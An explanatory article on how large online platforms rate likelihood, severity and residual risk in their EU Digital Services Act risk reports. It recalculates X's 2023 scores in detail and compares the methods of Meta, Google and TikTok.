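# Likelihood-and-severity scoring and residual risk ratings in platform risk reports under the EU Digital Services Act

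## What are these risk reports, and what do their ratings mean?

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the European Union's main law on online platforms. Its heaviest duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Every year these services must assess the "systemic risks" they pose to society, take measures against them, pay for an independent audit and publish the results. Most of the published reports rate these risks. The company scores how likely a harm is and how severe it would be, accounts for its existing safeguards, and labels the remaining risk, called the residual risk, as "low" or "medium", for example. The DSA does not prescribe this procedure, and companies wrote their own scales, so "low" may not mean the same thing in different reports.

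### Who must report, and on what

The European Commission, the EU's executive, decides which services count as very large. The threshold of 45 million users is about a tenth of the EU's population, and people who view content without an account count towards it. Facebook, TikTok, X, Wikipedia, Booking.com, Zalando and several pornography sites qualify. Search engines of the same size have a separate name in the law but the same duties, so "very large platform" can refer to both.

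Four articles matter most, in the text that the Council of the EU published on adoption:

- Article 34 requires providers to "diligently identify, analyse and assess" systemic risks that arise from the design, functioning or use of their service. They must do so at least once a year, and also before they launch a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The risks fall into four groups: illegal content; fundamental rights; civic discourse, elections and public security; and gender-based violence, public health, minors and people's physical and mental well-being.
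- Article 35 requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks found. It gives eleven examples, among them redesigning features, changing recommendation algorithms and verifying ages.
- Article 37 requires a yearly audit by an independent firm at the provider's expense. The auditor's opinion on compliance is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Anything short of "positive" comes with recommendations, and the provider has a month to set out how it will act on them or why it will not.
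- Article 42 requires publication within three months of receiving the audit report. The package includes the results of the risk assessment, the measures taken, the audit report and the provider's response to it.

Providers may cut confidential or security-sensitive passages from the public version, but they must send the Commission the full version with reasons for each cut. Article 42 also requires only a report of the *results*, so the public sees the rating and as much of the reasoning as the company chose to publish. The company keeps the supporting documents, which can include the underlying data and tests of algorithms, for at least three years, and regulators can ask for them.

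### The timetable so far

The European Commission designated the first nineteen services in April 2023. They made their first risk assessments that August and September but did not have to publish anything yet. According to the Commission's *Q&A on risk assessment reports, audit reports and audit implementation reports*, the deadline for publication runs from the audit, and the first audits were due between 28 August and 4 September 2024. Albert (2024), in *DSA risk assessment reports*, counted nineteen services that published reports between 22 November and 4 December 2024, out of twenty-five then designated.

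Most of the reports in that first batch covered the year to August 2023, so they were already more than a year old when they were published. Booking.com, Zalando and Pinterest released two years' reports together, while Meta, AliExpress and Wikipedia released only the newer one. The Commission holds that Article 42 requires the report for the current year, and that publishing the 2023 assessments was welcome but voluntary. A comparison of "the 2024 reports" can therefore set one company's 2023 scores beside another's from 2024.

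The reports have come out every year since. The European Board for Digital Services, which brings the national regulators together, also has to produce an annual overview of the most prominent risks. The first overview covered subjects ranging from child sexual abuse material to dangerous toys and addictive use of social media, according to the Polish regulator UKE in *First report of the Digital Services Council on systemic risks*. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026), a critical study of that overview, argues that the Board needs to examine the companies' assessments critically and draw on outside research.

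*5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reviews the reports published by 1 December, when the 2026 round was still incomplete. Child safety dominated these reports, and companies had gone from treating generative AI as an "emerging threat" to considering it in their assessments of every kind of harm. The review also warns that the reports do not address whether the companies are keeping users safe. More services will soon have to write risk reports. On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT (as a search engine), Reddit and Roblox under the Act and gave them until January 2027 to comply (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*).

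### What the law says about scoring

Article 34(1) of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires an assessment that is "proportionate to the systemic risks, taking into consideration their severity and probability". Read strictly, this means that companies should assess more severe and more probable risks more thoroughly, not that they must give each risk a severity score and a probability score.

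Recital 79 comes closer, although recitals, the numbered paragraphs before the articles, only guide interpretation and create no duties of their own. It states that providers should consider the severity of the potential impact and its probability when determining how significant a negative effect is. For example, they "could assess" whether the harm can affect a large number of people, whether it may be irreversible, and how difficult it is to remedy the harm and restore the earlier situation.

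Neither passage contains a scale, a formula or an acceptance threshold (a level fixed in advance above which a risk must be reduced further). A company could comply without using any numbers. The closest thing to a standard of evidence is recital 90, under which providers should use the best available information and scientific insights and test their assumptions with the groups most affected.

Articles 34 and 35 do not use the words "inherent" or "residual". Article 34(2) lists a platform's content moderation systems among the factors that influence its risks, which suggests assessing the service as it actually runs, with moderation in place. The companies chose to estimate the risk first without safeguards and then with them, which is a reasonable way to organise the work.

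Article 35 requires mitigation measures to be reasonable, proportionate and effective, but it sets no threshold for the risk that remains. On a plain reading, a platform with a "high" residual risk may be compliant if no proportionate measure would lower it, and a platform with a "low" one may still be in breach if it has neglected an obvious remedy. A residual rating therefore cannot establish by itself whether a platform complies.

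### The basic terms, in an invented example

Suppose a video-sharing service is assessing the promotion of counterfeit medicines.

Staff first score *likelihood*, which the DSA calls "probability". On a service with millions of uploads a day, nearly every kind of harmful content will eventually appear, so in practice likelihood often means frequency. For fake medicines, staff choose 4 on a scale of 1 to 5. They then score *severity*, which usually combines how grave the harm is, how many people it reaches and how reversible it is. Fake medicines can injure people permanently, but only a minority of viewers will buy them, so staff choose 4 again.

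Both scores are supposed to describe the *inherent risk*, meaning the risk the service would pose without safeguards such as filters, moderators or a way to report a video. This is hypothetical, since the company has probably never run the service that way. The company then combines the two scores into one level using a *risk matrix*, a grid with likelihood on one side and severity on the other. In this matrix, each cell holds the product of the two scores, with 1 to 5 counting as low, 6 to 12 as medium and 15 or more as high.

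| Likelihood | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | Severity 3 | Severity 4 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 low | 10 medium | 15 high | 20 high | 25 high |
| 4 | 4 low | 8 medium | 12 medium | 16 high | 20 high |
| 3 | 3 low | 6 medium | 9 medium | 12 medium | 15 high |
| 2 | 2 low | 4 low | 6 medium | 8 medium | 10 medium |
| 1 | 1 low | 2 low | 3 low | 4 low | 5 low |

Four times four is 16, a high inherent risk.

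Now the company looks at its *controls*, the policies, tools and design choices meant to reduce the risk. It has a filter for drug names, a ban on unlicensed sellers and a reporting button. *Control strength* is the score it gives them. Say the rule is that weak controls change nothing, moderate ones take one point off the likelihood and strong ones take two. Staff judge the controls strong, the likelihood drops from 4 to 2, and the *residual risk* is 2 times 4, or 8: medium. Had they judged the controls moderate, the answer would have been 12, which is also medium. With weak controls it would have stayed at 16. (Real companies handled this step in different ways; X, for one, multiplied the inherent score by a control score.)

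Scores like these sit on an *ordinal scale*, which gives only their order. A 4 is worse than a 2, but not necessarily twice as bad, so going from 16 to 8 does not mean that the harm has halved. *Prevalence*, by contrast, is a measurement. If the service sampled its traffic and found that 3 in every 10,000 views went to videos promoting fake medicines, someone else using the same definition and a comparable sample should get roughly the same number. A residual rating can draw on such measurements, but the matrix does not require them.

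A "medium" rating doesn't commit the company to anything either. If the company had decided beforehand that any residual score above 9 requires new measures, a 12 would require them and an 8 would not, although both are labelled "medium". The choice between "strong" and "moderate" controls could then determine whether the company had to act. Without such a threshold, the label records only the company's judgement that the remaining harm belongs in the middle band of its own scale.

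### Where the method came from

The sequence of inherent risk, controls and residual risk is older than the DSA. It is the standard layout of a corporate risk register, a table listing what could go wrong, who is responsible, how likely and how severe each event would be, and what the firm is doing about it. Internal auditors like to have figures for both inherent and residual risk because a large gap between them shows which controls the firm most depends on. ISO 31000, the general international standard on risk management, describes the wider cycle of identifying, analysing, evaluating and treating risks. It does not require a five-by-five grid, which is one of many techniques in a companion standard.

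X's *Report Setting Out the Results of Twitter International Unlimited Company Risk Assessment* (2023) explains that, "pending specific regulatory guidance", the company built its method from existing frameworks. X took note of risk assessments in other industries and named the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, the Digital Trust and Safety Partnership's Safe Framework, and human rights impact assessment guides and reports from the Danish Institute for Human Rights and the consultancy BSR.

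The idea of severity comes from the UN Guiding Principles, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. They judge a human rights impact by its scale (how grave it is), its scope (how many people it affects) and how far it can be remedied. Recital 79 of the DSA follows the same pattern, except that its examples leave out gravity. X's report includes all three factors but swaps two of the names, using "scope" for how grave the harm is and "scale" for how widespread it is.

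The Digital Trust and Safety Partnership is an industry body whose members include several of the large platforms. Assessments under its framework grade how mature a company's own practices are. X's control scale is similar. It runs from "weak" through "defined" to "optimised", and the descriptions mostly concern whether measures are documented, repeatable and regularly reviewed. These are good qualities, but a control score that relies on them can be excellent even when it is unknown how much harm the measures prevent.

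### Risk to the company and risk to other people

A risk register normally records threats to the firm that keeps it. Severity there means lost revenue, legal costs or a damaged reputation, and harm to customers counts only to the extent that it also harms the firm. Article 34 concerns effects on users and society, which can be very different from effects on the firm. A harassment campaign that drives forty local councillors off a platform with a hundred million users costs the platform almost nothing, but it may be a serious matter for the councillors and their voters. Aggressive automatic deletion protects a company from complaints about illegal content, but it also silences people who have broken no law. Article 35 addresses this by requiring providers to consider how their measures affect fundamental rights.

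The difference also changes what it means to accept a risk. If a firm accepts a "medium" risk in its own register and has misjudged it, the firm bears the loss. Under the DSA, the company decides how much risk is tolerable, but other people bear much of the harm. The UN Guiding Principles, which predate the DSA, address this problem by letting companies include human rights checks in their ordinary risk management only if the checks go beyond risks to the company and cover risks to the people whose rights are at stake.

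EU lawmakers seem to have borrowed the phrase "systemic risk" from finance, but its meaning there is of limited help in understanding the DSA. In *Elements for Effective Systemic Risk Assessment Under the DSA*, a study supported by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and two national regulators, among others, Broughton Micova and Calef (2023) write that financial supervisors worry about whether firms stay viable and keep providing their services. They call the DSA's concern with harm to society a novel and very different use of the term. EU financial law also defines systemic risk, as a disruption of the financial system that could seriously damage the wider economy. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) observe in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* that the DSA has no single definition, only its list of four groups of risks.

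A severity scale needs fixed reference points. Broughton Micova and Calef argue that in finance one can calculate what failure would look like. For many of the DSA's risk areas, there is no EU consensus on what a good condition is, let alone a collapse. So far, each company has decided for itself what a 5 out of 5 means for "civic discourse". The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025) reviewed the first published round of reports and found little uniformity and few specific metrics, because each platform and each auditor had largely taken its own approach without formal guidance from the Commission.

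## How did X calculate its scores?

X, formerly Twitter, published enough detail for readers to redo the arithmetic. Its first report, which describes the service as it stood around 31 July 2023, gives the scales, the formula, a score for every risk and the components of each severity score. Bernard (2024), in *Reading the Systemic Risk Assessments for Major Speech Platforms*, compared this report with those on Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and TikTok and found that X was far more specific about where its scores came from and what they meant.

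In 2023, X multiplied likelihood by severity and sorted the result into one of five levels of inherent risk. It then multiplied that level by a score for its controls and sorted the result again to get the residual risk. X has since reorganised the procedure from four phases into three (X, 2024; X, 2025), so this section describes only the 2023 version.

### Fifteen assessments

Before scoring, X broke Article 34 and the related recitals down into a list of risks. It then grouped these into fifteen assessments: five on illegal content, six on fundamental rights, two on elections and public security, and two on health, well-being and gender-based violence. X put risks together if they show up in similar ways or call for similar measures. For example, it assessed the rights of the child and the protection of minors as one subject, although the DSA lists them under separate headings.

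Each assessment gets only one set of scores, even when it groups very different risks. The public health assessment, for example, has one likelihood score for both disinformation campaigns about health and addictive use of the service.

For each assessment, staff filled in a template with the inherent risks, existing controls, remaining risks and scores. X lists the departments that took part, including engineering and government affairs, and notes that management approved the approach. X does not say who chose the individual scores or how staff settled disagreements. Many of the figures X cites are global, although the DSA concerns risks in the EU.

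### Likelihood

X defined likelihood by how soon the next incident might occur and whether such incidents had happened before.

| Score | Name | Next incident | Track record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Almost certain | Immediately or within days | Occurs on X every day |
| 4 | Likely | Within two weeks | Has occurred on X regularly |
| 3 | Possible | Within a month | Has occurred on X, or is common on comparable platforms |
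| 2 | Unlikely | Within six months | Has occurred on comparable platforms |
| 1 | Very unlikely | Within a year | Rare but could occur |

X said it had fitted the scale to a service where users create thousands of posts every second. That seems sensible, because nearly every risk would score 5 on a scale designed for a less busy service. Even on X's scale, seven of the fifteen assessments scored 5, six scored 4 and two scored 3.

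The scale measures only how soon the next incident is expected, so a harm that happens ten times a day scores 5, the same as one that happens a million times a day. X also never defined an "incident", though for some subjects the meaning is easy to guess. On public security, X used data on what had triggered its internal "sweeps" (searches for dangerous posts during emergencies) and concluded that incidents in the EU could happen as often as weekly, which fits a score of 4. For most other subjects, it gave no such basis.

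### Severity

The severity score has three parts, each of which X scored from 1 to 5:

- *Scope*, X's word for gravity, makes up 50% of the severity score. X considered physical, psychological, informational, economic and societal harm, with most emphasis on the first two.
- *Scale*, the number of people affected, makes up 40%. It runs from a negligible number (1) to most users of the platform (5).
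- *Remediability* makes up 10%. Despite the name, a high number is bad: 1 means that a remedy fully restores the earlier situation, and 5 means that none can.

The formula is therefore:

severity = (0.5 × scope) + (0.4 × scale) + (0.1 × remediability)

Illegal hate speech, for instance, scored 3 for scope, 4 for scale and 2 for remediability. The weighted scores add up to 3.3 (1.5 + 1.6 + 0.2), which X recorded as a severity of 3.

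X drew on the UN Guiding Principles when it gave gravity the most weight, and it treated remediability as an addition to the assessment rather than a central variable. It did not explain why it set the weights at exactly 50%, 40% and 10%. At 10%, remediability has little influence. The difference between a harm that X can fully undo and one that nobody can undo is 0.4 points, which changes the severity score only if the other two parts leave it near a rounding boundary.

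X never stated its rounding rule either, but all fifteen scores fit ordinary rounding, with halves rounded up. Terrorist content scored 4.9 and child sexual abuse material 4.5, and both became 5. Personal data went from 3.5 to 4, and consumer protection from 2.5 to 3. Rounding halves down would have changed only one final label in the report, moving consumer protection from Low to Negligible.

### From inherent to residual risk

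X multiplied likelihood by severity to get a score from 1 to 25, which it sorted into five levels. Scores of 1 to 4 are Negligible (level 1), 5 to 9 are Low (level 2), 10 to 14 are Medium (level 3), 15 to 19 are High (level 4) and 20 to 25 are Critical (level 5). Hate speech had a likelihood of 5 and a severity of 3, so its inherent risk was 15, or High. X raised rare crises of the highest severity to High as an exception, but this exception didn't apply in any of the fifteen assessments.

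X then replaced the score out of 25 with its level, so 15 and 16 both became 4, and 20 and 25 both became 5. It multiplied this level by the control score, on which 1 is the best grade and 5 the worst. It then used the same five bands to convert the product into a residual rating.

| Control score | Short description | Critical (5) | High (4) | Medium (3) | Low (2) | Negligible (1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
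| 5 Weak | Incomplete, informal, inconsistent | 25 Critical | 20 Critical | 15 High | 10 Medium | 5 Low |
| 4 Ad hoc | No standardised process | 20 Critical | 16 High | 12 Medium | 8 Low | 4 Negligible |
| 3 Defined | Documented, formalised, repeatable | 15 High | 12 Medium | 9 Low | 6 Low | 3 Negligible |
| 2 Managed | Documented and regularly managed, with a set process for feedback | 10 Medium | 8 Low | 6 Low | 4 Negligible | 2 Negligible |
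| 1 Optimised | Highest quality, regularly tested and monitored | 5 Low | 4 Negligible | 3 Negligible | 2 Negligible | 1 Negligible |

The columns show the level of inherent risk, and each cell gives the residual score and its label. Hate speech had an inherent level of 4 and a control score of 3, so its residual risk was 12, or Medium.

Reading down a column shows what each grade is worth. Ad hoc controls leave the label where it was. Defined controls lower it by one step for any risk that starts at Medium or above, and managed ones take a High or Critical risk down by two. (Weak controls raise most labels by a step, so a risk can come out worse with them than it was before X counted any controls at all.)

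### The fifteen results

The table below lists every assessment from the highest residual score to the lowest. X published the component scores and the final severity. Where two severity figures appear, the one before the arrow is the result of applying X's weights to the component scores.

| Assessment | Likelihood | Scope / scale / remediability | Severity | Inherent risk | Control score | Residual risk |
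|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elections and civic discourse | 4 | 4 / 4 / 3 | 3.9 → 4 | 16 High | 4 Ad hoc | 16 High |
| Terrorist content | 5 | 5 / 5 / 4 | 4.9 → 5 | 25 Critical | 3 Defined | 15 High |
| Child sexual abuse material | 5 | 4 / 5 / 5 | 4.5 → 5 | 25 Critical | 2.5 Defined | 12.5 Medium |
| Illegal hate speech | 5 | 3 / 4 / 2 | 3.3 → 3 | 15 High | 3 Defined | 12 Medium |
| Freedom of expression and information | 5 | 3 / 3 / 3 | 3 | 15 High | 3 Defined | 12 Medium |
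| Human dignity, non-discrimination and other rights | 5 | 3 / 3 / 3 | 3 | 15 High | 3 Defined | 12 Medium |
| Private and family life | 4 | 5 / 2 / 3 | 3.6 → 4 | 16 High | 3 Defined | 12 Medium |
| Public security | 4 | 4 / 4 / 4 | 4 | 16 High | 3 Defined | 12 Medium |
| Gender-based violence and illegal pornography | 4 | 4 / 4 / 4 | 4 | 16 High | 3 Defined | 12 Medium |
| Sale of illegal products and services | 5 | 5 / 4 / 3 | 4.4 → 4 | 20 Critical | 2 Managed | 10 Medium |
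| Public health and well-being | 3 | 5 / 4 / 3 | 4.4 → 4 | 12 Medium | 3 Defined | 9 Low |
| Personal data | 4 | 4 / 3 / 3 | 3.5 → 4 | 16 High | 2 Managed | 8 Low |
| Rights of the child and protection of minors | 3 | 4 / 3 / 5 | 3.7 → 4 | 12 Medium | 2 Managed | 6 Low |
| Consumer protection | 4 | 2 / 3 / 3 | 2.5 → 3 | 12 Medium | 2 Managed | 6 Low |
| Intellectual property | 5 | 2 / 2 / 2 | 2 | 10 Medium | 2 Managed | 6 Low |

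X rated inherent risk Critical in three assessments, High in eight and Medium in four. After accounting for controls, it rated residual risk High in two, Medium in eight and Low in five. X gave none of its controls the best or worst grade.

Six of the eight Medium ratings come from the same calculation, 4 times 3. Gender-based violence and freedom of expression differ in likelihood and in every component of severity, but both scored 12 because X rated each risk High before controls and graded the controls for each as "defined". Elections received a higher residual risk score than terrorist content, despite a lower inherent risk, because X graded its election controls as "ad hoc".

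The report has two inconsistencies, both in places where they would matter. One is on the human dignity page, where X printed a severity of 4, although the components add up to 3 and the summary at the back of the report lists the severity as "moderate", the name for a 3. This looks like a typing error. If 4 had been right, the inherent risk would have been Critical and the residual risk High.

The inconsistency about elections is harder to dismiss. X wrote that, with European Parliament elections due in 2024, a risk to democratic and electoral processes was "almost certain", the name of its top likelihood grade, 5. A few pages later it scored the same likelihood as 4, "likely". X may have been using the words loosely, but a 5 would have raised the inherent risk to 20, or Critical. With ad hoc controls, the residual risk would also have been 20, making it the only Critical residual rating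 in the report.

### Terrorist content and child sexual abuse material

These two assessments are worth following side by side, because they run in parallel until the control score.

X judged that terrorist content and child sexual abuse material both appear on the service every day, so it gave each a likelihood of 5. For terrorist content, it scored scope at 5, scale at 5 and remediability at 4, which gives a weighted total of 2.5 + 2 + 0.4, or 4.9. For child sexual abuse material, the scores were 4, 5 and 5, which gives 2 + 2 + 0.5, or 4.5. Both severities round to 5. Multiplying likelihood by severity gives each an inherent risk of 25, which is rated Critical and counts as 5 in the second multiplication.

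X scored its controls for terrorist content as 3, or "defined". Five times 3 is 15, the lowest score that counts as High. It scored its controls for child sexual abuse material as 2.5, also "defined". Five times 2.5 is 12.5, which is Medium.

X's control score of 2.5 for child sexual abuse material is the only one in the report with a fraction, and the published control scale has only whole numbers. X called these controls "defined", which means 3 on that scale, and its own matrix gives High for a Critical risk with defined controls. X put an asterisk beside "Defined" in the summary of results, but the published version has no corresponding note. If X had rounded the 2.5 up, as it did with severity scores, the residual risk would have been 15 and High, the same as for terrorist content. Rounding down to 2 would have given 10, still Medium, but X would then have had to call the controls "managed".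 With 2.5, X could call them "defined", the more modest description, and still rate the risk Medium.

This does not prove that X chose the number to get a particular result. Perhaps some staff wanted a 2 and others a 3, and they settled on the midpoint. It is also reasonable to grade these controls higher than those for terrorist content. Much child sexual abuse material consists of known images, which software can recognise by their hashes, or digital fingerprints. X matched uploads against hashes from the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children and others, and specialised staff reviewed every user report on the subject. Terrorist groups, by contrast, keep changing their symbols and code words, and crop or recolour images to get past automated systems.

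X did not make that argument. In its written explanation, it treated the two subjects together, describing the controls for both as "robust and proactive" and saying that both needed vigilance because offenders keep inventing coded language. It admitted gaps in its defences against child sexual abuse material. It could detect such material only reactively in Spaces, its live audio rooms, and its automated text detection might not catch every case. It also acknowledged that a Stanford report had highlighted failures of its automated systems. X did not explain in the published report why it scored one set of controls half a point higher than the other.

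### The reasons X gave

X explained some of its ratings. Its reasons for rating intellectual property Low, which match the scores, were that infringement affects few people, does limited harm and is easy to remedy, and that the controls were well established.

The High rating for elections has the clearest explanation. X expected influence operations to keep changing their tactics and to use generative AI to evade detection. It conceded that it could do more to step up its response quickly in individual countries, and it planned to hire election analysts and someone to deal with election regulators, which both fit a grade of "ad hoc".

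X's other explanations are thin. It attributed the mostly Medium residual risk for illegal content as a whole to a high or critical inherent risk "balanced against strong control measures", although three of the five control scores were "defined", in or near the middle of its scale. For fundamental rights, it described the remaining risk largely by repeating its definitions of Low and Medium. It also argued, plausibly, that a Negligible rating might be impossible for many risks without needless restrictions on users, but this does not help to distinguish a Low rating from a Medium one.

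X did not explain its individual component scores, and some are surprising. It scored the gravity of child sexual abuse material as 4, below the 5 it gave to the sale of illegal products, while its text describes the scope of child sexual abuse material as "very high". It also scored the scale of that material as 5, which means that most of the platform's users are affected. X was scoring the risk as it would be without any controls, which may explain the 5 for scale but not the 4 for gravity.

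The likelihood scores for minors and public health leave it unclear what counts as an incident. X gave the risk to minors a likelihood score of 3, meaning that an incident may occur within a month. The harms it listed for minors include bullying, exposure to shocking content and unhealthy comparison with others. X estimated that about 2% of its EU users were minors, which would be more than a million of its roughly 60 million logged-in users. Some of these harms presumably happened to some of them every day. A likelihood score of 5 would have made the residual rating Medium instead of Low.

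Public health also scored 3. That could be right if an incident is an entire health crisis, since X said such crises are infrequent. If an incident is a single harmful post, 5 seems more realistic, and the residual rating would rise from Low to High even though nothing on the platform had changed.

The residual labels also have written definitions, which fit some of the results badly. X defined Medium as moderate harm that remains despite controls, affects a moderate number of people and has "possible reversibility". It gave this label to child sexual abuse material after scoring the harm as impossible to remedy. The definition of Low implies that the harm is likely to be reversible, but X gave that label to the risks to minors, which also had the worst score for remediability. Better controls can make abuse rarer, but they don't make it easier to undo. X's formula combines likelihood and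 severity into a single number and reduces that number to account for controls, so the label can describe a milder harm when the harm may only be less common.

### Evidence for the control scores

X reported that posts containing hateful language received less than 0.01% of all post views. It also reported that, in one monitoring round under a voluntary EU code on hate speech, it dealt with 54.3% of notices within 24 hours and another 28.9% within 48 hours. Both measurements are relevant to how well X's controls worked, but X did not connect either of them to the score of 3 it gave those controls. The likelihood score couldn't reflect them either, because a service with about 500 million new posts a day would have many hateful ones even at a very low prevalence.

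Bernard found it hard to see how the listed controls reduced the inherent risks to the residual ones. He added that this was easy to notice only because X had set the risks and controls side by side, and would have been much harder to detect in the other reports he read. X's auditor, the consultancy FTI, received the full report but not the supporting documents, despite requesting them several times. FTI similarly objected in X's *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024) that many scores fell "without any material logic to support the reduction".

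X may have redacted some of the missing evidence. It removed the numbers of accounts it had suspended over child sexual abuse material and terrorist content, the share of successful appeals against some decisions, and whole entries in its lists of controls. Bernard also noticed an unexplained blank cell on the first page of the assessment of terrorist content, where the list of controls should begin. Some redactions plainly protect detection methods, but the reason for others is less clear. For example, X blacked out a figure for how much less reach its restricted posts receive, although an earlier page gives what looks like the same figure, 81%.

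A journalist had asked the European Commission for the full report in September 2023, less than two weeks after X submitted it. The Commission refused, and X published the redacted version on 27 November 2024, the last day allowed. The journalist argued that the redactions were excessive. In November 2025, the European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission's refusal to give public access* called the Commission's blanket refusal maladministration. It asked the Commission to assess the report individually, release as much of it as possible, including the parts X had redacted, and reply by 3 February 2026.

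## How did Meta, Google, TikTok and other platforms score their risks?

X published more detail than any other service in Bernard's comparison, and the companies scored different things. X made 15 broad assessments, while Meta rated 122 narrow risks. Google rated its services against 40 statements of possible harm. TikTok closely followed the headings of Article 34 and rated each risk only once, after taking its safeguards into account.

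### Meta

Meta publishes separate reports for Facebook and Instagram. In the 2024 reports, it turned the four groups of risk in Article 34 into seven and added an eighth for deceptive and misleading content. It then listed 19 "problem areas". Most of these correspond to one or a few of Meta's Community Standards, the rules on what users may post. The exceptions are disinformation, misinformation, and "voice and free expression". Within the 19 areas, staff identified 122 risks and gave each an inherent and a residual rating. Many internal teams took part, and Bernard thought a lot of work had gone into the assessment.

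For each problem area, Meta's reports give both kinds of rating and describe its rules, the trends it expected in 2024, its countermeasures and their limits. Under suicide and self-injury, for example, Meta reported that legal restrictions stop it from using its automated classifiers to look for harmful posts in Facebook groups.

Bernard does not describe how Meta combined 122 risks into 19 areas, and the method can change an area's rating. If an area has five risks rated 1 out of 5 and a sixth rated 5, the average is 1.7, which would be low on most scales, but using the highest rating gives 5.

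Because the problem areas follow the Community Standards, Meta mostly scored the risk that users would break its rules. Bernard found that product design came up mainly where it made such abuse easier or worse. Excessive use, lost sleep, social comparison, beauty filters and the amplification of divisive posts were missing or barely mentioned. People disagree about how much harm these do, but Meta gave no rating to any risk outside the 19 problem areas.

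Because Meta's scores are tied to its own rules, a change in the rules can also change the score. In early 2025, Meta began to allow more derogatory language, particularly about immigrants and transgender people. An assessment that looks for violations could therefore find fewer of them even if users see more derogatory posts. Meta wrote in its 2025 reports that it had assessed the risks of this change beforehand and taken suitable measures (Bernard, 2025, *Platforms Report to EU Regulators Under DSA*).

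Meta seems to have rated Facebook and Instagram separately, but the 2024 ratings differ in only 3 of the 19 areas, and the text of the two reports is almost identical. Matching residual ratings would not be very surprising, since the services share their rules and most of their controls, but inherent risk should depend more on who uses a service and what they can do there. Instagram differs from Facebook in its users' ages, its focus on creators and its privacy norms, and Bernard did not see these differences reflected in the report. Liberties and EPD, two European civil society organisations, had the same concern. The coarse scale may partly explain the similarity, because with only four or five levels, two services can pose quite different risks and still receive the same rating.

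In 2025, Meta kept its general approach but changed the categories. It renamed "hate speech" as "hateful conduct", to match its own rules, and moved disinformation into the section on "coordinated inauthentic behaviour", its term for networks of accounts that mislead people about who runs them. As a result, 2025 has no separate disinformation category to compare with the 2024 rating.

### Google

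Google's *Report of Systemic Risk Assessments 2025* (2025) covers all five of the company's designated services (Search, Maps, Play, Shopping and YouTube) and sets out the method in detail.

Google's staff start from a list of "risk statements", each describing a possible harm. Bernard counted 40 in the first published report. Twenty-seven concerned fundamental rights, perhaps because Google had already written such statements for its human rights assessments. Almost half concerned the design and functioning of the services, including biased policies and AI systems that fail to work as intended. Meta's list covered few such risks.

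For each statement, staff look for the causes of the risk and the relevant evidence. Some of the evidence is counts, such as the number of actions against illegal content. Google says that other factors, such as the severity of hate speech, required professional judgement.

Staff then estimate the inherent risk from severity and probability. Severity has two parts:

- *Scope* is the number of people the risk could affect, including people who do not use the service. (X called this "scale".)
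- *Impact* is how far the harm can be reversed. Google called it "remediability" until 2024 and changed the name because it found "impact" more intuitive.

Google does not score the gravity of a harm separately. It considers gravity as part of "impact", which covers effects on physical, mental and financial well-being and whether a remedy could restore people to their earlier condition. X's formula gives gravity far more weight than remediability, so the two methods could rank the same harms in opposite orders. Suppose one user loses their savings to fraud but gets the money back, while another user's home address spreads across the internet and nobody can remove it. X's weights would tend to make the fraud more severe, while Google's definition of impact would tend to make the leaked address more severe.

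Probability covers both likelihood and frequency. Google mentions the prevalence of content that breaks its rules, how widely it might spread, the number of cases and the number of successful appeals. Much of this information comes from its transparency reports.

Google gives severity more weight than likelihood when it combines the two. On a five-by-five grid that multiplies the two scores without weighting, a rare catastrophe (likelihood 1, severity 5) and a daily nuisance (likelihood 5, severity 1) both score 5. Google's weighting ranks the catastrophe higher, in line with human rights guidance. However, Google's description of this step does not give the weights or the number of points on the scale, so readers cannot work out whether the rare catastrophe would also outrank a moderate harm that happens every day.

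To produce the residual rating, Google next scores its "preparedness", its equivalent of control strength. It considers whether it has relevant policies, features, processes, metrics and formal controls, and how much they cover, as well as other measures such as taking part in industry initiatives. It then judges how far all this prevents or significantly addresses the harm, which is the only part of the assessment that concerns results.

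Google considers its recommendation algorithms, content moderation, terms and advertising systems twice: once when it estimates inherent risk, because Article 34(2) lists them as factors that influence risk, and again as safeguards when it judges preparedness. This may be unavoidable, because a recommendation algorithm can either spread a harmful video or limit its reach. But inherent risk excludes safeguards, so it is hard to say what a moderation system contributes to it.

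Google discloses more than X about who approves its ratings. It calibrates the results across its services so that staff apply the method consistently. Central staff, the people responsible for each risk and the leaders of each service then approve the ratings. A separate compliance function checks that the company has identified and reported the risks properly. The consultancy BSR and the accounting firm KPMG helped design the method.

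Google did not publish most of its results. Three of the original 40 statements applied only to Play. If the other 37 applied to all five services, Google would have produced 188 residual ratings (37 × 5 + 3), but it published no table of them. Bernard found that Google discussed some examples in vague terms, describing a risk as having "one of the higher" ratings or giving only its inherent or only its residual level. Google disclosed almost nothing about the risks for which it gave no example.

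This had changed little by 2025. The annexes of the 2025 report list the risk statements, the mitigation measures and the consultations, but the contents page shows no table of ratings. Google wrote that YouTube's data practices turn "a significant inherent risk into a much lower residual risk", a phrase that Bernard had quoted from the first report. ECNL's *Five Critical Lessons from Three Years of DSA Risk Assessments* (2026), a review by a civil society organisation in The Hague, criticises YouTube's report for concentrating on mitigation measures instead of assessing individual risks.

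Google did publish some general findings in 2025. Search had lower risks to freedom of expression and higher risks from harmful content, while Maps had the opposite pattern. Fraud, malware, scams and the malicious sharing of private information remained a concern because determined offenders keep adapting. Some residual risks had fallen slightly since 2024, which Google attributed partly to better automated systems. Google also found that its preparedness was generally highest where the inherent risk was greatest. If so, the residual ratings should vary less than the inherent ones. Without the ratings, outsiders cannot check this or see how large the improvements were.

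Google says it used the same method in 2023, 2024 and 2025, with "targeted enhancements". It now has 42 risk statements, and it recalibrated the inherent risk ratings to reflect outside changes such as the spread of generative AI.

### TikTok

TikTok explained its 2023 method in a one-page annex. It took its list of risks almost directly from Article 34(1) and subdivided only illegal content, so it covered all fundamental rights in a single assessment, for example. The list did not fully cover harm to people's physical and mental well-being, and it almost entirely omitted risks from the design of the service.

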